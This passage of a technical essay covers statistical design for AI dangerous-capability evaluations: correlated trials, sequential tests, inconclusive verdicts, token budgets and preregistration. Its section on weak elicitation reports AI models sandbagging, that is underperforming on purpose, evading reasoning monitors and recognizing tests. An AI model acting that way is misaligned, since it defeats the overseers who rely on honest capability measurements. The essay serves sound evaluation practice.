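With p at 20% and ρ at 0.5, a is 0.2 and b is 0.8. The first attempt at a task has an 80% chance of failing. A failure is evidence that the task is hard, so after one failure the second attempt has a 90% chance of failing, and after five failures the sixth has a 97% chance. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a 59% chance that all six attempts at a task fail. The chance that every attempt fails on all three tasks is 0.59³, or 21%.

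| ρ | Effective sample size | Chance of 18 failures at p = 20%, using effective sample size | Chance of 18 failures at p = 20%, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 32% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 41% | 32% |
| 1 | 3 | 51% | 51% |

The two methods agree when repeats are fully independent or fully redundant, but in between, the shortcut understates the evidence. At a ρ of 0.5, the beta-binomial LLR is −1.20, equivalent to about seven independent failures, while the shortcut gives five. Both are far too few for the evaluator to reach a decision.

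The gap can be larger for rare events. Suppose a benchmark has 20 templates with 25 prompts each, the harm rate is 1% and ρ is 0.1. The chance of seeing no harmful output is 0.7% if the prompts are treated as independent, 23% if it is calculated from the effective sample size, and 8% under the beta-binomial model. Kaur therefore recommends reporting a bound from a model of the dependence, and advises against using the effective sample size to calculate an exact interval.

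The same model also changes how to interpret a success. Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones gave an LLR of 2.96, which is enough for a verdict of danger on that one network. With ρ at 0.5, the same results give an LLR of only 1.17 as evidence about similar networks.

The beta distribution is an assumption. The model that can break into a third of networks also has an average success rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.5, yet it fails all 18 attempts 30% of the time, not the 21% that the beta distribution gives. The evaluator can't estimate ρ from 18 failures, because the results don't vary. She has to take it from older models or a positive control, or show how her conclusion changes across a range of values.

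### How strong the correlation is in practice

A ρ of 0.5 is realistic for AI agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models 64 times on each question in two benchmarks. On GAIA, where agents use tools to answer questions, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On FRAMES, where they combine facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

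The value of ρ also varied with the model. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time with a ρ of 0.30, and GPT-5 succeeded 44% of the time with a ρ of 0.63. An evaluator who uses a ρ measured on a weaker model may therefore underestimate it for a stronger one. These are question-answering tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide to network attacks.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as a sign of reliability, because the agent gives consistent results. But if an evaluator wants to generalize from a few tasks, that consistency also means that repeats add little information. One of their formulas calculates the standard error as if all repeats were independent, which is wrong both for the success rate on questions of this kind and for the success rate on these particular questions. With 64 attempts per question and a ρ of 0.5, the standard error is 5.7 times too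 small for the first and 1.4 times too large for the second.

Two sets of questions can have the same average score but differ in how correlated repeated attempts at the same question are. NIST reports that a group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two sets of reasoning questions. On Penguins, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, and their success varied more from question to question. Repeating questions would therefore be more useful for Formal Fallacies, while adding new ones would be more useful for Penguins.

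### When the unit of analysis is unclear

Correcting for dependence requires knowing what counts as a trial. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, whose responses scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. If each prompt is a trial, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card gives the number of prompts with a harmful response, not the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't calculate the rate per response. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card reports that about half the responses to one flagged prompt were affected, which suggests a strong correlation within prompts.

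Kaur argues that the rate per response is the relevant one, because users receive responses. That is true for someone who asks once, but an attacker can resend a prompt until it works. For attackers, the share of prompts on which the model fails at least once in five tries is more informative. A developer could easily report both rates.

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents gave the information about dependence that a reader would need to interpret the results. Kaur proposes a template for reporting the trial unit, the number of responses per prompt, ρ and the effective sample size, all of which a developer could work out from its own records.

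Some researchers already account for repeated tasks. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calculates its main interval by resampling whole tasks, and *GraSP* (2026) resamples both runs and tasks. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such analyses, argues that the statistics have existed for decades and that evaluators lacked a standard tool. Tools for small samples are less mature. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers one but acknowledges that it reports no validation of its intervals for repeated runs.

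### More tasks and fewer repeats

The most dependable remedy is to treat the task as the unit of analysis and use more tasks. The table shows how many tasks an evaluator needs to clear a model that never succeeds, if the evaluator uses a beta-binomial SPRT with ρ = 0.5 and checks it only after each task is complete.

| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
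| 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 |

She needs only 18 attempts if each is on a different network, but 48 if she makes six attempts per network. Mustahsan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for estimating an average. With 400 attempts in total, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. Their example implies a ρ of 0.83, which is higher than any they measured, but the reduction is still 65% when ρ is 0.5.

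Repeating questions also has diminishing returns. Miller considers a benchmark on which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Making two attempts per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and making four reduces it by half. Even unlimited attempts would reduce it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the benchmark includes.

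The drawback is the cost of building tasks. If a new task costs C and each attempt costs c, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

attempts per task. With ρ at 0.5, an evaluator whose networks each cost as much as 25 attempts should make five attempts at each one. If the tasks come from templates, she should count the templates and write new ones, since another variation of an old template is partly a repeat.

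For a red team, each trial is a whole campaign, which may take days of expert time. But a campaign is far more likely to succeed than a single message, so p_high should be higher. If half of all campaigns would succeed against a dangerous model, five independent failed campaigns are enough to limit the missed-danger rate to 5%.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

Giving two models the same tasks makes a comparison between them more precise, though it doesn't help test either model against an absolute threshold such as p_high. Miller shows that it reduces the variance of the difference between their scores whenever the two models tend to do badly on the same questions. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this variance falls by half without any extra trials.

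Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which one model succeeds and the other fails. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to succeed on such a task. When there are few of these tasks, an exact calculation is safer than their large-sample formula. For the new model to be significantly better at a one-sided 5% level, there must be at least five such tasks. If there are only five, it must win them all, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening by luck. Repeats of one task don't count as separate wins.

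### Clustered standard errors and resampling

Clustered standard errors correct for dependence after the trials are over. Miller's formula takes every pair of results in the same group, multiplies their deviations from the average, and adds these products to the ordinary variance. If results in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error bars widen. The method requires no estimate of ρ and no further trials.

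The clustered standard error needs many groups because it relies on the central limit theorem. If a model fails all 18 trials across three tasks, every deviation is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. A model with a 20% success rate and a ρ of 0.5 would produce this result 21% to 30% of the time in the two examples above, so the nominal 95% interval would miss the true rate at least that often.

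*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and keeps all the results in each. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the results within each group, which makes it more conservative. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) finds that resampling only individual runs dramatically understates uncertainty for agents that operate computers, and proposes the hierarchical bootstrap instead.

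Neither version can draw a success from 18 failures, so the resulting interval has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tests a partial remedy, adding an invented individual to the data before resampling. This prevents a zero-width interval, but with only three tasks, an invented task would have a large influence on the result.

### Hierarchical models

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present HiBayES, an AISI software package for fitting hierarchical models, the kind that optstop uses. It can handle several levels at once, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. They argue it remains reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where conventional methods typically fail.

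The package needs no extra trials, but it takes more skill to use, because the evaluator has to choose prior distributions, run a simulation to fit the model and check that the simulation has converged. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same package, reports that such models are still rarely used in AI evaluation.

That study also compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap on an agentic benchmark, and the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a prior can keep an estimate close to the wrong value. As noted earlier, intervals from optstop's similar model missed the true rate too often. Pilditch found that a beta-binomial version did no better and was much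 harder to fit.

With three tasks and no successes, the prior largely determines how much the tasks appear to differ. A developer who assumes the tasks are similar can conclude that 18 failures are strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. The evaluator should therefore fix the prior before testing and also report the result under other plausible priors.

One of the package's suggested rules is risky with small samples. Luettgau and colleagues would call two models equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose a new model succeeds once in five attempts, which gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 59% with a uniform prior. An older model with an interval from 8% to 12% would then count as equivalent. The new model would look safe because there was so little data, so an equivalence test with a limit set in advance is better.

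### Betting on whole tasks

The betting tests can avoid assumptions about ρ by placing one bet per task. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* recommends this for dependent groups, using either the group's average score or an e-value calculated for the whole group. The evaluator then multiplies the results across independent groups.

For the network attack, let S be the share of attempts that succeed on one randomly chosen task. Her earlier bet becomes

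1.1875 − 0.9375S.

If the average success rate on tasks of this kind is at least 20%, the expected value is at most 1, no matter how strongly attempts at the same task depend on each other. The guarantee therefore doesn't require a model of how the tasks differ.

The disadvantage is that six failures at one task multiply her money by 1.1875, the same as a single failure would. She needs 18 failed tasks, or 108 attempts, to reach $20, compared with 48 attempts for the beta-binomial SPRT. Repeating a task makes S less variable, which helps only when some attempts succeed.

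The shorter test's error rate depends on its assumptions about how success varies between tasks. If tasks follow the beta distribution, a model at p_high has a 1.5% chance of failing all eight. If the model can break into only a third of networks, the chance is 4.0%. That is most of the 5% allowed for wrong verdicts of absence, and the test can also reach that verdict in other ways. When a wrong verdict would be catastrophic and new tasks are affordable, one attempt at each of 18 tasks is better because it takes the fewest attempts and needs no value for ρ.

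### Random task order

Running tasks in random order adds almost no expense and prevents a streak of easy or hard tasks from determining the result. Pilditch's stopping tool requires shuffling whenever task order might be related to difficulty. Shuffling is off by default in Inspect, the AISI evaluation software that the tool works with, so evaluators have to turn it on.

If tasks are drawn at random, a single test can also cover a varied set of them. Hait distinguishes the mix of tasks an evaluator cares about from the mix she runs. If 70% of the threat comes from one kind of attack, the evaluator can draw that kind 70% of the time and apply one test to all the results at the full 5% error rate, but she then has no separate guarantee for each kind.

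*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* warns that randomizing the order of trials does not remove dependence within groups. If the evaluator shuffles 18 attempts at three networks, she still has evidence from only three networks.

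## When evaluators should withhold a conclusion

An evaluator whose 18 failures come from only three networks can't conclude that the capability is absent, but she hasn't found a dangerous capability either. She should report "dangerous" only if the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reaches the upper boundary and she has confirmed the successes. She should report "absent" only if the LLR reaches the lower boundary in an evaluation that could have detected the capability. She should report every other result as "inconclusive."

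Sometimes a result is inconclusive because the evaluators ran out of trials before the LLR reached a boundary, and more trials would settle it. In other cases the attempts never gave the model a fair chance to succeed, and more trials of the same kind would be wasted.

### Running out of trials

Suppose an evaluator can run at most 30 attacks and is testing a success rate of 5% against one of 20%, with both error rates at 5%. By the stopping table, the SPRT clears a model at trial 18 with no successes, at trial 27 with one and at trial 36 with two, which is beyond her limit. Six successes within 30 trials would have ended the test with the conclusion that the model is dangerous. If she reaches trial 30 without crossing a boundary, the model must therefore have succeeded two to five times, and the result is inconclusive.

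The chance of each verdict depends on the true success rate:

| True success rate | "Dangerous" | "Absent" | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 63% | 34% |
| 11% | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| 20% | 73% | 2.9% | 24% |
| 40% | 99.8% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

An inconclusive result is most likely when the true rate is near 11%, in the middle of the indifference zone, where the LLR has no drift towards either boundary. But a third of tests at p_low and a quarter of tests at p_high also run out of trials before reaching a boundary, so the evaluator can't infer from an inconclusive result that the true rate lies between p_low and p_high.

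A developer with a launch date may ask the evaluator to choose the more likely hypothesis anyway. After 30 trials, the log-likelihood ratio is −2.04 with two successes, −0.48 with three, 1.08 with four and 2.63 with five. She could call the capability "absent" after two or three successes and "dangerous" after four or five. The table shows how this policy and two simpler ones affect the error rates.

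| How she reports an unfinished test | False alarm at 5% | Missed danger at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| By the sign of the LLR | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Always absent | 2.5% | 27% |
| Always dangerous | 37% | 2.9% |

Choosing a verdict by the sign of the LLR more than quadruples the chance of missing a dangerous model. A better rule wouldn't help much, because the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for a given false-alarm rate, implies that any rule that always chooses between two verdicts within 30 trials and keeps false alarms to 5% will miss a model at p_high at least 15% of the time.

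A safety evaluator doesn't have to give a verdict that her data can't support, but some tests must end in a classification. *An Adaptation of Stochastic Curtailment to Truncate Wald's SPRT* (Finkelman, 2003) studies computerized exams that stop after a preset number of questions and must classify every student as proficient or not proficient.

She could also choose a better limit. She can't clear any model on trials 28 to 30, so a limit of 27 would clear just as many. A limit of 36 would raise the chance of clearing a model at 5% from 63% to 77%, while the missed-danger rate would rise only from 2.9% to 3.5%. When a budget is tight, the limit should be a trial number at which the stopping table allows a verdict of absence.

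If more money arrives later, the evaluator can resume an unfinished test from the same log-likelihood ratio with the same boundaries, as long as the model, the tasks and the elicitation haven't changed.

### Faults that more trials can't fix

Suppose the model fails every attempt, but there is a 10% chance that some unnoticed fault would make even a dangerous model fail every time. A dangerous model with a 20% success rate then fails n times in a row with probability

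0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^n.

If there is a 10% chance that a fault in the evaluation makes every attempt fail, a capable model has at least a 10% chance of failing all n attempts, however large n is. The likelihood ratio therefore can't fall below 0.1, so the log-likelihood ratio can't reach the −2.944 needed to conclude that the capability is absent at the 5% level. Its lowest possible value is −2.30. To reach that conclusion, the evaluator first has to show that the chance of such a fault is below about 5%. Running more attempts and seeing them fail can't establish this, since the fault would produce those failures too.

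A fault may also ruin only some attempts. If it makes success impossible in half of them, a model with a true success rate of 20% will succeed in 10% of attempts. The 30-trial test would then clear the model 27% of the time instead of 3%.

A positive control can reveal faults that would affect any model, such as a server that rejects every connection. An evaluator who hasn't run one has little basis for putting the chance of a fault below 5%, so she should not conclude that the capability is absent. But a successful control doesn't rule out faults specific to the new model, such as refusals or deliberate underperformance.

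### Attempts that end too soon

A token limit can make a capable model appear to fail every time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an evaluator had capped attempts at 10 million tokens, the SPRT would have cleared every model at trial 18, including the version of Mythos Preview that succeeded in six of ten attempts at the full budget.

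*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found the same problem on shorter hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates increased by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If its success rate rose steadily with each doubling, it would pass 20% at about 14 million tokens. The same model would then be at p_low with one budget and at p_high with another, so a threshold should specify the token budget.

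Longer tasks usually need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest attacks first. AISI measured task length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimated the length at which models succeed 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

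An evaluator can check whether a budget is large enough by seeing whether performance is still rising at the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) counted a model as having leveled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, it gained less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In other fields, larger budgets made little difference. All six models tested on a set of medical conversations leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and nearly doubling the limit to 30 million tokens on one software-engineering benchmark added only 0.3 points.

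This check doesn't work when every attempt fails, because the success curve is flat at zero whether the model lacks the ability or keeps running out of tokens. On a staged attack like The Last Ones, the evaluator can look at how many of the 32 steps the model completed and whether it was still making progress when the attempt ended. If it was, she should raise the token limit and start a new test.

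Evaluators may be able to afford more tokens. AISI's attempts at up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, so 30 attempts at one such task would cost around $300. The total grows when evaluators repeat this across many tasks and models. An evaluator who can't pay for the budget a serious attacker would use can still report that the capability is absent at 10 million tokens, but she should always state that limit. She should also put an expiry date on the finding, because falling token prices will make larger budgets available to more attackers.

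### Weak elicitation, refusals and deliberate underperformance

Better tools can raise a model's success rate as much as a larger budget can. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a benchmark. With a new set of tools and prompts called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt each and all of them with several attempts. More trials with the original tools would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

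Feedback can also affect how well a model scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Repeated submissions added 9 points when the models didn't know whether an answer was right and 25 when they did. Real attackers often get this kind of feedback, for example when they try a stolen password and see whether it works, so a test without it may understate the danger.

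Developers have sometimes discovered only after an evaluation that their elicitation was weak. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of safety policy changes that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes comparing the red team's skills and labor with those of the attackers it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors can probably elicit more than lone terrorists could. It can't match everyone who might work on an openly released model, but it can use the techniques they publish and repeat the evaluation as those techniques improve. This works only if the developer keeps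 the model on its own servers, because the developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts of the institute's own tests and found refusals as well as faults in how models used their tools. A model that refuses an attack may still be able to carry it out for someone who gets around its safeguards, so evaluators should test a version trained not to refuse. If they can't, they should at least count refusals separately from failed attempts.

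A model that recognizes a test might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research argued that models available when it wrote probably couldn't do this selectively. That argument is weaker for newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the result shows that it can sandbag, not that it did so in its capability tests. But it does mean that a reasoning transcript with no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence that a model tried its best.

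Kaur explains why a larger sample wouldn't expose sandbagging. If a model adopts one strategy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that choice. The evaluator can learn about the strategy by running more trials, but not about the ability it conceals.

One remedy for sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others, in the hope that training stops it from deliberately underperforming. Redwood Research points out that a model might sandbag on only one especially important task. If ten tasks were split evenly between training and testing, that task might be in the test set, and training would never penalize the sandbagging. Fine-tuning also fails if graders can't tell a poor performance from the model's best.

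### Broken tasks, unreliable graders and changed rules

A test result reveals little about a model's ability if the task is impossible, because any model would fail, or if the answer is in the training data, because the model may simply recall it. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

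Graders can make both kinds of mistake. Let f be the share of failed attempts that a grader wrongly marks as successes, and m the share of successful attempts it wrongly marks as failures. The success rate the evaluator sees is

p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f.

If f is 20%, a model that never succeeds appears to succeed at exactly the rate p_high. If f is zero and m is 50%, a model at p_high appears to succeed only 10% of the time. Running more attempts doesn't fix either problem.

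Small thresholds make grading much harder. For an attacker with 50 attempts and a 10% chance of success deemed acceptable, p_high was 0.21%. A grader that wrongly passes just 1% of failures would report nearly five false successes for every real one from a model at p_high. The evaluator needs to measure f and m on attempts whose true outcome she knows. If f is close to the threshold, she also needs a person to check every reported success before she adds it to the LLR.

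Changing the rules midway can make a result impossible to interpret, even if each change is sensible. In 2024, according to its log, Anthropic also replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with others it considered a stronger test. The new tasks may well have been stronger, but an outsider couldn't easily tell whether they were better or just more convenient. An evaluator who changes the tasks, scoring or elicitation after seeing results should start a new test, report the old one and split the permitted missed-danger rate between the two tests.

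In an adaptive audit, ending before the auditor has used the full search budget is another reason to withhold a pass.

### What a success can still establish

Most of these faults hide successes, and few create false ones. An evaluation that is too weak to show that a dangerous capability is absent can therefore still produce good evidence that it is present.

The implications of a success depend on the threshold. One success in 30 attempts doesn't show that the success rate is 20%, and if the other attempts all fail, the SPRT clears the model at trial 27. But if the threshold is whether the model can do something at all, one real success may be enough to show that it can. Kaur calculates that if a procedure would produce a false finding with probability ε, a reproduced success is 1/ε times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one. If ε is 5%, the likelihood ratio is 20, slightly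 above Wald's upper boundary of 19.

To confirm a success, the evaluator should reproduce it in a clean environment and check that the model didn't find the answer online, exploit a fault in the scoring or receive help from a person. This is much easier for a network attack than for a written biological plan.

### What an argument for absence has to include

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written with AISI, sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks the capabilities to cause unacceptable cyber risk.

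The developer starts with risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a person without security training might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Next, the developer chooses test tasks that stand in for each scenario and justifies them with expert opinion or human baselines. Finally, the developer shows that the model doesn't raise the attacker to a higher level of skill on those tasks, and that the tests followed good practice against weak elicitation and sandbagging.

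Goemans and colleagues also ask developers to list "defeaters", the ways each step of the argument could be wrong. Most of the faults described above belong on that list. Running a positive control and measuring the grading error address two of them. An SPRT that crosses its lower boundary is evidence for only one step, the model's performance on the chosen tasks.

The link between those tasks and a real attack may be the weakest step. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) describes a team at Anthropic that tried to set thresholds from combinations of narrow skills, such as hacking, planning and social engineering. After months, they felt they couldn't defend the resulting arguments. They then turned to more realistic tasks and worked backwards from simulated deployments, but Duvenaud still doubted whether they were measuring the hard part of an attack.

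For new kinds of attack that nobody can yet test for, the template relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety case if one appears. Goemans and colleagues also avoid numerical risk thresholds, because they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. That is a reason not to present a success rate below 20% as a measured probability of catastrophe. Evaluators can still set p_high, because it is a success rate on stated tasks.

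### Deciding after an inconclusive result

A statistical verdict describes the evidence, but a release decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Two successes in 30 attempts give a likelihood ratio of 0.13, which favors the lower rate without reaching Wald's boundary. Under Kaur's rule with even prior odds, this ratio is low enough to justify deployment if a missed danger is five times as bad as an unnecessary delay, but far too high if it is 100 times as bad. Evaluators can report the result as inconclusive in either case.

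When an evaluation is inconclusive, a developer can still release the model with stronger protections. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3, without having determined that the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required higher safeguards both for a model that had reached a capability threshold and for one that Anthropic hadn't yet determined to be far enough below it. Claude Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on key evaluations, so Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The new measures included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and limits on outgoing data to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if it later found the model to be below the threshold.

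In 2025, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5's reasoning model as "High" risk in biology, the level below Critical, although its *GPT-5* system card acknowledges there was no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex system card*.

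OpenAI faced such a case with its Astra model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about its plan to delay the release.

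Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, models rated High need safeguards before deployment, while models rated Critical also need them during development. Waiting for certainty would have left Astra in development without protections it turned out to need. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. By then Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. It had escaped the browser's sandbox and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. These confirmed successes settled whether Astra was Critical, which the preliminary evaluations had left open. OpenAI released the model on September 3 with stronger safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

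Developers do still conclude that models lack dangerous capabilities at the level of concern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the models could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but did not reach the Critical level. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models above the threshold.

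### Whether "inconclusive" becomes an excuse

Critics have reason to worry that a third verdict gives developers too much room. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. After the release of Claude Opus 4, a commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether the company had technically kept its commitment by describing the model as "not yet determined" to have passed the threshold. A developer could use the same ambiguity to release a model without safeguards, and a regulator or cautious manager could use it to delay a useful model indefinitely by asking for more studies.

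Uncertainty can also delay action by others. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic took precautions with its own models but found that uncertain evidence was a weak basis for asking other companies or governments to act.

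It is best to decide before testing what will happen if the result is inconclusive. That decision also affects how much effort a developer has reason to put into the evaluation. If the default is to release the model unless the test finds it dangerous, a model at p_high would be released 27% of the time with a limit of 30 attacks and 68% of the time with a limit of 10. A developer who wants to release the model therefore benefits from running a weaker test.

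If the default is to apply extra safeguards unless the test finds the capability absent, a developer who wants to avoid them has to pay for a longer test, because a test of ten attacks can never clear a model. However, with a limit of 30 attacks, a model at p_low would receive unnecessary safeguards 37% of the time. That rate may be acceptable for additional filters or monitoring, but it would be high for a ban, so the default should be proportionate and have a review date.

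A default offers limited protection if the company that wrote it can change it. Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, partly because of the zone of ambiguity, and the safety goals in its new roadmap are public but not binding. If a company gave a copy of its plan to a regulator or outside evaluator, it could still change the plan, but the change would be visible.

### A protocol to register before testing

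Some developers already fix their methods in advance. The team behind *CT0* (2026), an AI system for cybersecurity, froze its prompts, decision thresholds and random seeds before running its decision tests, and set a fixed computing budget for its agent benchmark. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the evaluator should write down at least the following and give a dated copy to someone outside the team:

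1. **The claim.** Name the exact model version, the attacker, and the number of attempts and tokens that attacker could afford. Derive p_high from these and state p_low.
2. **The trials.** Define what counts as one trial. List the tasks, the random order, the tools and prompts, and the token and time limits. State how the analysis will handle repeated attempts at the same task.
3. **The stopping rule.** State both error rates, the boundaries and the maximum number of trials. For 5% against 20%, a maximum of 36 is better than 30.
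4. **The checks.** Say how often a positive control must succeed, how large a grading error is acceptable, and how to test for refusals and sandbagging. If a check fails, the evaluator can't report the capability as absent.
5. **Invalid trials.** List the faults that void a trial, such as a server crash. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should apply the list, because discarding only inconvenient results would bias the test.
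6. **Changes.** Any change to the model, tasks, scoring or elicitation starts a new test with the LLR at zero. State how many new tests are allowed and how they share the permitted error.
7. **The actions.** Specify what follows from each of the three verdicts, who is responsible, and when an inconclusive result comes up for review.
8. **The record.** Commit to publishing every trial in order, including voided ones, with the LLR at the end and the reason for stopping.
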